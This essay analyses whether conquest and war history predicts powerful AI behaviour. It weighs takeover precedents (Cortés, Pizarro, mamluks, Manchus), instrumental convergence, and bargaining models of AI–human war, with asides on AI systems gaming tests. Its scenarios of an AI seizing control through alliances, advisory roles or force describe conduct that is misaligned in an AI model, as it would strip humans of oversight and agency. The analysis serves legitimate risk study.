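# Whether the history of great-power conflict can predict how powerful artificial agents would behave

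## The question and the terms it needs

In debates about advanced artificial intelligence, people often cite the past conduct of powerful states and conquerors as evidence of what a powerful artificial agent would do. Some point to the Spanish conquest of Mexico or the British settlement of Australia and conclude that an AI system with a large enough advantage would seize control. Others point out that strong states trade with most of their neighbors most of the time, and conclude that such a system would mostly bargain. The two camps reach opposite conclusions by the same reasoning, which fits in three lines:

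1. Past powerful agents did X with some frequency.
2. Powerful artificial agents belong to the same class as those past agents.
3. So powerful artificial agents will probably do X about as often.

The first line is the frequency premise and the second is the membership premise. Either can fail while the other holds.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* offers a good example of the inference. The essay pairs thirteen feared failures of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) with historical cases. At Hastings in 1066, a few thousand Norman and allied troops defeated an army from a much larger kingdom, and the essay concludes that a superintelligence with a comparable edge "would occupy the Norman position relative to humanity". Another essay, *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, states the membership premise explicitly, basing its comparison on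 the shared behavior of "power-seeking entities, be they human conquerors or advanced AI systems". Members of that class seek power by definition, which leaves open whether a given AI system belongs to it. The essay largely concedes this, since it lists among its assumptions that efforts to give AI systems the intended goals will have failed.

### Base rates, with a tram line as the example

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a class of past cases, which a forecaster uses as a first estimate for a new case. Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) takes an example from the book *Superforecasting*, in which a good forecaster is asked whether a particular American family owns a pet. The forecaster starts with the share of American households that own one, about 62 percent, and only then considers the family's particular circumstances. The households are the reference class, the set of past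 cases to which the forecaster assigns the new one.

Taking the outside view means forecasting from such a record rather than from the details of the case at hand. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Kahneman describes how he came upon the idea in the 1970s while leading a team writing a school textbook. The members guessed that they needed about two more years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The expert had known this when guessing about two years along with everyone else, and the book ended up taking eight years.

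Edinburgh's tram extension shows the method with better data. The city council planned to extend its line to Newhaven, at a base cost of about £164 million, and hired consultants to check the budget. Oxford Global Projects' *Reference Class Forecast for the York Place to Newhaven Project* began with 152 light-rail projects from around the world and tested which of them were comparable. Cost overruns differed significantly between extensions and new lines, but not by region, length or date, so the consultants kept only the 89 extensions.

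Half of those 89 had overrun their estimates by more than about 17 percent, a fifth by more than 57 percent and a tenth by more than 86 percent. The council had set aside £43 million for unexpected costs, or 26 percent of the base cost, which brought the budget to about £207 million. Of the past extensions, 61 percent had stayed within that margin. So the base rate, which doesn't take the project's design into account, gave the council a 39 percent chance of overspending.

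The consultants then looked at what had caused past overruns, which was mostly immature designs, late additions such as extra stations, bad ground and slow procurement. Edinburgh had already frozen its route and moved some of the underground utilities, so they thought the project might be less risky than others in its class. They could not say by how much, and kept the 39 percent figure. The line opened in June 2023, on schedule and within budget, according to Modern Railways' *Edinburgh Trams opens Newhaven*.

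One tram line proves very little about the forecast, and an overrun would not have refuted it either. Kahneman likewise calls the accuracy of the expert's figures for the textbook "surely a fluke". Better evidence comes from *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, a study of 107 projects, which found that the average overrun fell from 38 to 5 percent after planners adopted the method.

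Even with trams, the forecast depends on the choice of class. Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Survival of the Un-fittest*, reports average overruns of 44.7 percent for rail projects, 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20.4 percent for roads. The 89 tram extensions averaged 32 percent. A planner who filed the Newhaven line under "rail" would have started almost 13 points higher than one who filed it under "tram extensions", though both would have been taking the outside view. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The Edinburgh consultants followed British government guidance, which offers a rule of thumb that the class should be broad enough for statistics, normally at least ten projects, and narrow enough for a true comparison. They could check whether a class was narrow enough because they had data on several kinds of completed project. Nobody can yet do the same for artificial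 agents with the power of a state, because there are no past cases to compare.

How the cases in the class were selected also matters. The economist Albert Hirschman studied eleven development projects and concluded that planners' ignorance of the obstacles ahead typically helps, because people who are already committed find inventive solutions. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested the idea on 2,062 projects and found that Hirschman's pattern was rare. Far more often, costs exceeded the forecast and benefits fell short of it. Generalizing from a list of famous conquerors risks the same mistake, because the list leaves out powerful agents who had the chance to conquer and did not take it. The list can show that conquest happens, but not how often such agents choose it.

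### From trams to wars

Forecasters also use base rates for war, though the records are thinner. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), a review of *Superforecasting*, gives the example of North and South Korea, which last fought about fifty years ago. The chance of war in any one decade should therefore be no more than about 20 percent. North Korea has since lost many of its foreign allies, which makes it less likely to start a war, so the forecaster might lower the estimate to 15 percent.

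The 20 percent serves here as a prior, the probability that a person gives to a claim before counting the evidence in question. Putting the adjustment into odds shows how much work the evidence does:

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{war})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{no war})}$$

A probability of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and 15 percent means odds of 3 to 17, or about 0.18. To move from the first to the second, the forecaster must think the loss of allies is about 0.7 times as likely if a war is coming as if it is not. Evidence this weak changes the forecast only slightly, so the final probability depends almost entirely on the prior, the probability the forecaster started with. This is why people who disagree about artificial agents argue so much over which prior to use.

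A prior need not be a base rate, since someone who has never counted wars can still draw a prior about them from a theory or a hunch. Beck, in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, complains that forecasters use "base rate", "outside view", "reference class" and "prior" interchangeably, and draws a distinction that matters a good deal for war. A person picked at random from a population in which 5 percent have red hair has a 5 percent chance of having it. But if North Korea tested long-range missiles in 5 percent of past years, the chance of a test next year is not 5 percent in the same sense, because a government decides whether to test and has reasons for its decision. Beck would still start from the 5 percent, but it can mislead badly once the underlying conditions have changed.

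### Great powers and artificial agents

A great power is a state strong enough to fight any other state and to shape affairs beyond its own region. Scholars have never settled how strong that is. Lind (2024) measured what the states that scholars agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990 had in common, then applied the resulting thresholds to the present. Only the United States and China met them. Mearsheimer (2025) also counts Russia, which Lind classes as a regional power. The two would therefore get different figures for how often great powers attack their neighbors, because only Mearsheimer's would include Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

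The behavior that X stands for also needs to be defined carefully. Mearsheimer says that great powers constantly compete for power, with war as a background possibility, but are not constantly at war. On his account, the frequency of X is close to 100 percent if X means "compete" but far lower if it means "go to war in a given year". An argument that establishes the high figure for competition and then draws a conclusion about war has switched from one meaning of X to the other.

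Many of the precedents people cite are not great powers. Cortés led a small expedition, and *Precedents for the Unprecedented* also draws on the British East India Company, the Bolsheviks, rabbits in Australia and cancer cells. Widening the class of precedents adds more cases, but they resemble one another less.

In this report, a powerful artificial agent is an AI system, or a group of them, with its own goals and power comparable to or greater than a state's. A group might be thousands of copies of one system working together. The term excludes chatbots that answer questions. It also excludes weapons and advisers that a government controls, because their actions are part of the government's conduct. Much of the debate concerns misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals conflict with those of the people they affect, but an agent can have its own goals without much conflict.

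"Comparable" requires less than it may suggest. Lind found that great powers often had only a quarter or a third of the leading state's economic output. The Soviet Union, whose output peaked at about 44 percent of America's, remained a major preoccupation of the United States for decades. If something similar holds for artificial agents, one could be as important as a great power long before it could defeat the strongest state.

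### Attacking, winning and the treatment of the defeated

Arguments from history tend to run together three separate questions: whether a powerful agent would attack, whether it would win, and how it would treat those it defeated. Attacking, in this sense, includes taking control by stealth or by degrees, as the East India Company did when it went from trading in India to taxing and governing much of it. The worst outcome requires a bad answer every time:

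$$P(\text{harsh rule by the agent}) = P(\text{attack}) \times P(\text{win} \mid \text{attack}) \times P(\text{harsh rule} \mid \text{win})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that each factor is one half, so their product is one eighth. If someone concludes from the history of conquest that a superior attacker always wins, the middle factor rises to one and the product rises to one quarter. The other two factors stay at one half, because evidence about winning is not evidence about attacking or about mercy.

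Cortés is the usual example, and his case bears mostly on whether a small force can win. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, examines how small European forces came to control large territories. A takeover here means seizing a society's main resources and decisions against the will of those who held them. At the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. So a small force can topple an empire if it can recruit the empire's enemies. The victory doesn't show how many commanders in Cortés's position would have tried. Kokotajlo adds that the Spanish later betrayed their allies and broke the treaties they had signed, which bears on how victors treat others, including those who helped them win. He also writes that the cases prove nothing about AI and that "successful"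 means only that the conquerors achieved their goals.

Winners have behaved very differently from one another. In the cases that *Precedents for the Unprecedented* collects, British settlers in Australia seized the land and devastated the Aboriginal population. The Normans pushed aside the English elite and rebuilt landholding and law around their own people. The Manchus, who took Beijing in 1644, bound local Chinese elites to their new dynasty. Napoleon reorganized much of Europe and then lost to an enormous coalition. All four were included because they attacked, so they can't be used to estimate how often powerful agents attack. They do show that knowing who won isn't enough to predict what happens to the losers.

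Agents usually attack when they expect to win, so the success rate of past attackers overstates how well an average powerful agent would have done had it attacked. Peace is also hard to interpret, because a state that left its neighbor alone may have preferred trade or may have doubted its chances of winning. An artificial agent with better chances would share only the first motive.

### Four views of the inference

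Some people think powerful agents take what they can. They accept both premises and read the record as one of conquest and seizure wherever the advantage was large enough. Others think powerful agents usually bargain. They also accept both premises, but find that settlement is the common outcome and war a destructive exception. A third group thinks history teaches the causes of war, not how often it happens. They reject the frequency premise and apply the past to artificial agents only where the conditions that produced particular wars recur. A fourth group thinks no past class of agents fits. They reject the membership premise, so they think even a perfect count of what states and conquerors did would describe a different class of agents.

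## The view that powerful agents take what they can

People who hold this view rely on lists of conquests and on a theory of why agents with very different aims would all want power. The longest list is in *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which the economist James Miller published in January 2026. Miller pairs each warning about artificial superintelligence with cases in which a similar pattern "has already caused serious harm", because warnings about something nobody has ever encountered are easy to dismiss as fantasy.

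Some of his thirteen risks concern the people who build AI, who may race one another or go ahead with projects they expect to end badly (Pearl Harbor is one of his parallels). Others concern systems that game their makers' tests, as Volkswagen's engine software did by cutting emissions only when it detected a test. Three bear directly on whether a powerful agent would seize control: the risks that the stronger party takes over, that agents with different goals converge on seeking power, and that hired forces turn on their employers.

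Miller draws a modest conclusion and a bolder one from these cases. The modest one is that fears about superintelligence match things that keep going wrong in the world. The bolder one is that, as history often shows, "the stronger party dictates the future while the weaker party effectively loses all agency". He doesn't expect a superintelligence to repeat any particular conquest. It would only need to be in the conquerors' position, with a large advantage over people who had come to depend on it. A catalogue of cases is good evidence for the modest conclusion because it shows that such things can happen. The bolder one is about what usually follows from an advantage, so cases where the stronger party failed to get its way matter as much as cases where it succeeded.

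### Two takeovers step by step

In 1644 rebels under Li Zicheng captured Beijing, and the last Ming emperor to rule there killed himself. The Ming general Wu Sangui held Shanhai Pass on the Great Wall, with the rebels on one side and the Manchu army on the other. Wu allied with the Manchus, opened the pass and helped them beat the rebels. The Manchus then entered the capital, put their own emperor on the throne and spent the next decades conquering the rest of China. In Miller's AI version, a government in a crisis calls in a powerful system as an emergency ally and places it at the center of military and economic decisions. The government later regrets the bargain but can't undo it.

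In the other case, the takeover came from inside the palace. The Ayyubid sultans of Egypt bought boys from the Turkish and other steppe peoples, cut them off from their families, converted them to Islam and trained them as elite cavalry, called mamluks, who legally belonged to the ruler. Having no base of support outside the court was supposed to keep them loyal, and for a time it did. When Sultan al-Salih Ayyub died during a war, his mamluk officers controlled the main army, the forts and the treasury. They used that position to manipulate the succession, and within a few years they had removed the dynasty and ruled Egypt themselves.

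The mamluks are a closer parallel to AI than most of the conquerors, because their owners selected and trained them to obey. But both the mamluks and the Manchus needed an opening as well as strength, and they took power when the throne was empty or contested. The mamluks had served for years before then, and the Manchus had fought the Ming for a generation without taking Beijing.

Miller's list of hired forces also includes several that lost. Carthage eventually crushed the mercenaries who mutinied over their pay. Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the Janissaries, the Ottoman slave infantry, in 1826. The Wagner Group's march on Moscow in 2023 ended within about a day. A reader of the essay pointed out that most governments are not controlled by their national guard and that bodies usually hold off parasites, and asked why the defenses that work in those cases would fail against a superintelligence.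 Miller agreed that including successful defenses would have made the essay stronger.

### Why different aims might lead to the same behavior

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will all find power and resources useful. Miller takes it from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who set it out in 2008. For example, a system built to cure cancer and a system built to calculate digits of pi have unrelated goals, but both need computing power and energy, and neither can finish its work if somebody switches it off.

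The reasoning behind the claim is simple enough to write down. Let $V_g(R)$ be the best result that an agent with goal $g$ can reach using resources $R$. If $R'$ contains everything in $R$ and something more, then

$$V_g(R') \ge V_g(R)$$

because the agent can always leave the extra resources unused. This holds for nearly any goal, apart from goals that concern the resources themselves, such as leaving humans in charge of them. No malice comes into it. In Miller's words, power-seeking "only requires the system to be competent".

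However, the inequality compares having more with having less, and leaves out what an agent must risk or give up to get more. An agent that tries to seize a power station may lose the fight, when it could have bought the electricity. So instrumental convergence gives almost every agent a motive to acquire power, but doesn't determine whether it would do so by force, by purchase or by making itself useful.

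Defenders of this view think history can test it, because if final goals make little difference to behavior, people with opposed goals should act in much the same way. Miller finds this pattern among revolutionaries. The Jacobins, the Bolsheviks, Castro's followers in Cuba and the Iranian revolutionaries of 1979 wanted very different societies, but all of them sought control of the army, the police, the press and the courts. He also finds it in religion. Medieval popes fought kings over who appointed bishops, since bishops controlled land and taxes, and the Jesuits became confessors and tutors to monarchs. The East India Company, which wanted profit, also acquired an army and a tax system.

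This is the view's best historical evidence because it concerns motive as well as success, but it is weaker than it looks. All these agents were human, so a common human appetite for status and control would explain the pattern equally well, and an AI system might lack that appetite. Revolutionaries are also a selected group, because they have already decided to take over a state. Quietist sects and utopian communes had large ambitions too, but most never tried to capture a police force.

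One of Miller's examples, the US Department of Homeland Security, doesn't support his argument. Congress created the department by merging existing agencies, so it had immigration enforcement, transport security and disaster response from the start. Miller describes it as an agency that started with counterterrorism and accumulated those functions later.

A better test comes from another part of his essay, on how institutions drift from their founding values. Francis of Assisi founded his order on radical poverty. Within a few generations, many Franciscans were living off houses and endowments that others nominally held in trust for them, and the order was promoting friars who could deal with bishops and donors. The Spiritual Franciscans resisted, but the church sided with their opponents. The pull toward resources overcame a goal that opposed it, as one would expect from instrumental convergence,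 but the change took generations and came mostly through gifts and promotions.

### Three conquests by small forces

Kokotajlo's 2020 post is narrower than Miller's list. It uses three cases, all involving conquerors from the same part of Europe within a few decades, to examine how large an advantage a conqueror needs. The table gives his figures, except for the date of the fall of Cuzco, the Inca capital. That date, 1533, comes from Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, part of a history textbook.

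| | Attacker's own force | What it faced | Time taken | Existing disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico | About 500 men, 13 horses, a few cannon | An empire of several million people | 1519 to 1521 | Resentment of Aztec rule; smallpox arrived later |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru | 168 soldiers | A larger empire than the Aztecs' | 1532 to 1533 for the capital; 1572 for full control | Civil war and an epidemic |
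| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean | Usually about 1,000 men | Far wealthier states, some with more cannon | 1506 to 1513 | Local conflicts |

Cortés and Pizarro both got an audience with an emperor, took him hostage and gave orders through him. Pizarro was let in because he had promised to come in peace. He ambushed the emperor Atahualpa at their meeting, ruled through him for months and then killed him. He next governed through a puppet, Manco Inca, who escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements before his rebellion failed. Afonso, a Portuguese commander, had a narrower aim, which was to capture the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean and shut everyone else out.

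Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home, even though they knew the country far better than he did. He guesses that they would have lacked the strategic and diplomatic cunning that the Europeans had learned from earlier conquests. Pizarro, for example, could copy Cortés when he fought the Incas, who had never met such an invader.

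He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it has a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the place and is bitterly divided. Its technology and cunning need only be "better but not that much better". So an AI system might take over through superior software and persuasion, without inventing any new physical technology. He suggests picturing a war in which humans with AI advisers defeat humans without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

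Kokotajlo was answering an argument he had heard from Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, among others. As he summarized it, an agent needs more power than the rest of the world combined to take over, so it would have to begin as something like the United States or China, or else grow much faster than everyone else for a while. Researchers call a lead large enough to dominate all rivals together a decisive strategic advantage. He replied, in effect, that an agent could take over with a much smaller lead than a count of soldiers or wealth would suggest.

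### How well the cases hold up

Kokotajlo's basic facts are about right. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World* gives Cortés 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, slightly more than Kokotajlo does, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. Kokotajlo's view of the technological lead is more doubtful. He calls it modest because steel, horses and gunpowder were old in Europe, but the Aztecs and Incas had none of them. The military historian John Guilmartin, in a 1991 study of the fall of the Inca empire, put more weight on old technologies such as horses than on guns. An army with no experience of cavalry can't easily work out how to fight it during a battle. A few hundred men in the Americas therefore had a very large advantage in each fight, and "not that much better" understates it.

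Readers of the post objected most often that disease, rather than the conquerors, was responsible for the conquests. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had seized the emperor and fled the city, that it also killed Cortés's native allies, and that the final battle was hard fought. The chronology is right, but it supports his case less than he thinks. Cortés's early success owed nothing to the epidemic, but it ended in a rout in the summer of 1520, when he lost the capital and many of his men. Smallpox then killed the new Aztec emperor and a great many others before Cortés came back to besiege the city.

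He argued that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90 percent, they would still have enormously outnumbered the Spanish. When challenged, he added the caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading several histories. He should have kept it for the two American cases. His argument considers only how many people disease killed, and the objection is stronger still in Peru, where its worst effect was on the chain of command. An epidemic had killed the previous emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths set off the civil war. A hostage-taker benefits more from a contested throne than from a smaller army. The Macmillan textbook likewise lists disease alongside boldness, weapons and native allies, without singling out any one of them as the cause.

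Local allies raise a different problem. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* describes communities that saw Cortés as a chance to strike back at the Aztecs, and adds that the Aztecs might have crushed him without such allies. Kokotajlo accepts this and counts it in his favor, since recruiting allies is what he means by diplomacy. He is right that it refutes the view he was answering. By his figures, Spaniards made up only about 0.5 to 1.2 percent of the army that took the capital, yet they ended up ruling the country.

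But the native allies made that army very large, and it faced 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The Spanish were a minor partner who gained control of a coalition about as strong as its enemy, and they could do this because many people already wanted the empire gone. One reader pointed out that in parts of Africa and Brazil, where there was no central government to capture, local people played the Europeans off against each other. An AI system that copied Cortés would need many humans willing to fight on its side.

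Afonso is important to the argument because neither plague nor civil war explains his success. Critics replied that he took ports, not civilizations. Kokotajlo had already said that ports were Afonso's aim, and he answered that Malacca, at least, was a city-state whose population and army were far larger than the attacking force. That is a fair answer about Malacca, but he still lacks the kind of case he needs, in which a tiny force conquers a healthy, united empire. The two empires that fell were in turmoil, and Afonso, who had no such turmoil to help him, did not conquer the great land empires. Contrary to the post, he also had not completed his plan by 1513. His assault on Aden failed that year, so the Portuguese never closed the entrance to the Red Sea.

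### Conquerors chosen because they conquered

The remaining objection is that anyone can find three astonishing conquests in several thousand years of war. Kokotajlo anticipated this and argues that three such successes from one small region in one short period are unlikely to be luck. When he began writing, he knew about Cortés and Pizarro but had never heard of Afonso. He predicted that a similar story must exist from about the same time, looked for one and found it. This is a real but mild test, because he might have found nothing. He adds that the conquistadors' few successes were not accompanied by many failed attempts.

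He is wrong on that last point. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés in Mexico, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro at the capture of Atahualpa, landed in Florida in 1539 with roughly 600 men and died three years later having conquered nothing. Both commanders had horses, steel and previous experience of conquest, the advantages that are supposed to explain the victories, but neither found an empire whose ruler he could seize. These failures show that the three famous cases can't be used to estimate how often small forces win. The claim that small forces occasionally win still stands, because one success is enough to support it.

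The cases give even less help with how often powerful agents attack in the first place, since every agent on a list of conquerors attacked. In the odds formula used earlier for North Korea, the ratio that carries the evidence is

$$\frac{P(\text{everyone on the list attacked} \mid \text{attacks are common})}{P(\text{everyone on the list attacked} \mid \text{attacks are rare})} = \frac{1}{1}$$

and multiplying by one leaves the odds where they were. The length of the list could carry some information, but only next to a count of the agents who had a similar chance and left it alone.

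A list of takeovers leaves out powerful agents that did not take what they could, such as Ming China. Between 1405 and 1433, the Chinese admiral Zheng He led fleets with more than 20,000 men to Malacca, Calicut and Hormuz. Although his troops fought in Sumatra and Ceylon and the Ming court expected tribute, China did not annex the ports, and its officials later ended the expeditions. Afonso later came to seize the ports Zheng He had visited, with perhaps a twentieth of the men.

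A reader of Kokotajlo's post asked why takeovers are not more common today if small forces can do so much. Kokotajlo replied that coups backed by the CIA might be a modern case, and that few conflicts now stay isolated from the great powers. Another reader argued that conquest could once pay for itself because armies fed themselves from the enemy's countryside. Modern armies also need fuel, spare parts and precisely made ammunition, which they cannot get that way, and a wrecked country is rarely worth what it costs to take. If that is right, states may still want other people's land but leave most of it alone. This reason for restraint would be weaker for an artificial agent that could fight cheaply or take what it wanted without wrecking it.

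## The view that powerful agents usually bargain

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both could do better by agreeing on a division that reflects who would probably win. People who hold the bargaining view think this gives powerful agents, including artificial ones, a strong reason to settle, whatever their goals. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued for this view in an online exchange that began with an argument for the opposite.

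In *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. One of his premises is that instrumental convergence would lead a misaligned AI to try to do this if it could. Barnett objected that this proves too much, because the same reasoning would seem to apply to humans. Dung replied that a powerful human agent who was perfectly unified and cared nothing for anyone else probably would try to take control. He found it hard to say what a less unified or less indifferent agent would do.

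Barnett bases his own argument on a view held by many social scientists, perhaps most, that war is usually more wasteful and riskier than trade for rational parties who can communicate and know enough about each other. A standard economic model assumes that a person shares no goals with a random stranger. Economists have extended it to firms, countries and alliances, yet it rarely predicts war as the normal state of affairs. Barnett adds that most people at any given time are not in a war zone. He concludes that misaligned AIs would probably trade and compromise with humans, though he accepts that the chance of war might be above 10 percent.

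### The bargaining range

The model behind this argument comes from the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asks why wars keep happening even though they are costly. He argues that the common explanation, that a state goes to war when it expects to gain more than it loses, is incomplete, because the other side could concede the expected gain in advance and spare both of them the losses. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show what stopped them from making such a deal.

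Suppose that states A and B are dividing something of size 1, and that A's share is $x$. If they fight, A wins the whole thing with probability $p$, and the war costs them $c_A$ and $c_B$. War is then worth $p - c_A$ to A and $1 - p - c_B$ to B. A prefers a deal if $x$ is greater than $p - c_A$. B prefers it if $1 - x$ is greater than $1 - p - c_B$, which is the same as $x$ being less than $p + c_B$. Both prefer the deal when

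$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

This interval is the bargaining range, the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is $c_A + c_B$, unless it is cut off at the point where one side gets everything, so some deal exists whenever fighting costs both sides anything.

For example, suppose A and B dispute a pot of 100, A has a 0.7 chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. War is worth 70 − 10 = 60 to A and 30 − 10 = 20 to B, so both would prefer any division that gives A between 60 and 80. If they split the pot 70 to 30, each gets 10 more than it could expect from fighting. The calculation doesn't depend on what either side wants the pot for, which is why Barnett thinks that different goals don't make war likely.

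Fearon's result depends on a few assumptions. Both sides must know that there is one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. Each must prefer getting half of what is at stake for certain to an even chance of all or nothing. The stakes must also be divisible. Fearon thinks that states can usually divide things, since they can pay each other or link one issue to another. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But some things are hard to divide. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over who would become king of Spain, and only one person could take the throne. Whether humans can switch an AI system off seems similarly hard to divide, although one side could still pay the other to give way.

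The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker. Fearon deliberately leaves out leaders who benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he considers them very important in practice. An AI system might have no such leaders, but the governments it bargained with still would.

Barnett calls the economic models of war "generally our most well-tested", based on decades of observations. Fearon's article sets out a theory that others could test in that way, and uses historical cases to suggest that its explanations are plausible, but it isn't itself such a test. It proves that a better deal than war exists. Barnett's argument also requires that the parties will usually find the deal and keep it.

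### Engineered humans, emulations and shared values

Barnett also asks people whether genetically engineered humans would try to disempower everyone else or would trade and compromise. He asks the same about human emulations, which are computer simulations of human minds. He reports that most people expect compromise in both cases, even if the engineered humans evolve into a separate subspecies and the emulations become vastly more powerful than biological humans.

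People who worry about AI usually reply that these cases are different because engineered humans and emulations would share human values. Barnett answers that in the standard models, agents keep the peace because they would lose from war and gain from trade, not because they share values.

He is right that the bargaining range exists with or without shared values, but shared values affect its width, because $c_A$ and $c_B$ include everything each side dislikes about fighting. An emulation that would hate to kill its human relatives counts their deaths as a cost, while an AI system that is indifferent to humans counts only its own losses. Suppose this indifference lowers A's cost in the earlier example from 10 to 1. The range shrinks from 60–80 to 69–80, so a deal still exists, but the most that B can get falls from 40 to 31. Each side also has less room to misjudge the other. The intuitions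 Barnett collects can't settle how much this matters, since nobody has dealt with an engineered subspecies or an emulation.

The computer scientist Wei Dai, who replied to Barnett, thinks empathy must be part of why humans are as peaceful as they are. Barnett objected that people presumably had empathy in 1500 too, when war was more common, so it can't explain why today is relatively peaceful. He suggested other possible causes: people are richer and have more to lose, long-distance trade makes war more expensive, populations are older, and women can vote. He had little confidence in any of them. Dai clarified that he meant there would have been even more wars without empathy, both then and now.

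Barnett's objection doesn't refute Dai's claim, because a factor that stays constant can still keep the number of wars down throughout, even though it can't explain a change. But history can't confirm the claim either. Every state on record consisted of people with some capacity for empathy, so there are no states without it to compare them with.

### Do scholars know why wars happen?

Dai had looked into the game theory of war, and his impression was that economists "are still pretty confused". The simplest model predicts a settlement. Researchers have added complications to explain why wars happen anyway, but they don't agree on which is right. Dai saw no strong reason to defer to the literature over one's own judgment. Since many of the complications predict war, he thought war might even be "the default in some sense" among agents that simply pursue their goals.

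Scholars agree more about what needs explaining than about what turns a particular dispute into a war. In their survey of the field, the economists Baliga and Sjostrom accept Fearon's starting point that a contested territory or a balance of power can't explain a war without some account of why the parties didn't settle. But Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a single war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon concedes that states always have secrets and never have a higher authority to enforce their deals, so these facts alone can't explain why one dispute ends in war and another doesn't.

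This weakens Barnett's appeal to the models, but it doesn't show that war is the usual outcome. We can't tell how often bargaining fails from a list of the ways it can fail, or from a proof that a good deal exists.

### When the two sides disagree about the odds

In the example with the pot of 100, both sides knew that A had a 0.7 chance of winning. Dai imagines that the AIs expect to win with 99 percent probability while the humans think their own chance is 50 percent. The AIs will refuse anything less than 99 minus their cost of war, and the humans will refuse anything less than 50 minus theirs. A deal has to satisfy both:

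$$(99 - C_{\text{AI}}) + (50 - C_{\text{human}}) \le 100$$

A deal is therefore possible only if the combined costs of war, $C_{\text{AI}} + C_{\text{human}}$, are at least 49, about half the value of everything the two sides are fighting over. If war would cost each side only 10, the AIs would demand at least 89 and the humans at least 40, which adds up to 129, more than the 100 available.

Barnett accepted that human irrationality could cause a war in this way. But he said humans are already irrational and mostly at peace with one another, and asked why replacing one irrational party with a rational one would make war more likely. The arithmetic suggests that a rational party can recognize the other side's mistake and still prefer to fight. The AIs may understand that the humans are overconfident and would settle for 40. But conceding 40 would leave the AIs with 60, and they expect 89 from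 a war.

Dai's own answer was that people can judge their chances in human wars from a long record, but they have no record of wars with AIs, so their beliefs could be wildly wrong. The war between Russia and Japan in 1904, which Fearon describes, fits this explanation well. Russian leaders thought they were almost certain to win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two estimates add up to nearly 150 percent, about the same as in Dai's example. Most European observers shared Russia's view, because few of them knew how much the largely untested Japanese army had improved in the previous decade.

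Japan repeatedly offered to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia made no real concessions because it didn't believe Japan would dare to attack. Japan could hardly correct this mistake, because Russia had no reason to believe its claims about how good its army was, and explaining its plan of attack would have helped Russia defeat it. Japan attacked and won the war. An AI system that wanted to persuade humans of its strength could run into the same difficulty, since a convincing account of how it would win might also show humans how to stop it. It could perhaps demonstrate its abilities on an unrelated problem, but humans would then have to work out how much those abilities would help it in a war.

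Fearon argues that perfectly rational parties with the same information would agree about the odds, so disagreements must come from secrets or from limits on people's reasoning. He also gives a reason to suspect limits on reasoning. A government whose opponent refuses to back down should conclude that the opponent is probably stronger than it had thought, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis had lowered their estimate of their own chances for this reason. If human leaders are that bad at revising their estimates, Dai's figure of 50 percent could persist through a lot of negotiation.

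### Promises that a stronger party has no reason to keep

Dai thought another cause of war might be even more likely. Even if humans and AIs agreed on a fair division today, the humans might have no way to know that the AIs wouldn't take everything once they became more powerful. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side can't be trusted to keep it later. It can cause war even between rational parties that have no secrets from each other.

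In a simplified version of his model, the pot produces 100 a year for ten years, and a war would settle who gets all the remaining income. Humans have a 50 percent chance of winning this year, but only 10 percent from next year on. War costs each side 10.

- If the humans fight now, they can expect half of 1,000, minus 10, which is 490.
- If they wait, the most the AIs can give them this year is the full 100. From next year the AIs need to offer only what a war would then be worth to the humans, which is a tenth of 900, minus 10, or 80. The humans end up with at most 180.

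So the humans attack, although both sides would prefer to split the income evenly for ten years, which would give each of them 500. The AIs can promise an even split, but they will have no reason to keep the promise once they are stronger. In Fearon's account, the declining side fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, so the humans have a reason to attack even if they don't fear being attacked.

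Concessions can create the same problem if they make the other side stronger. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that Fearon thinks both had wanted to avoid. Humans who gave an AI system data centers or factories in exchange for peace would have the same worry.

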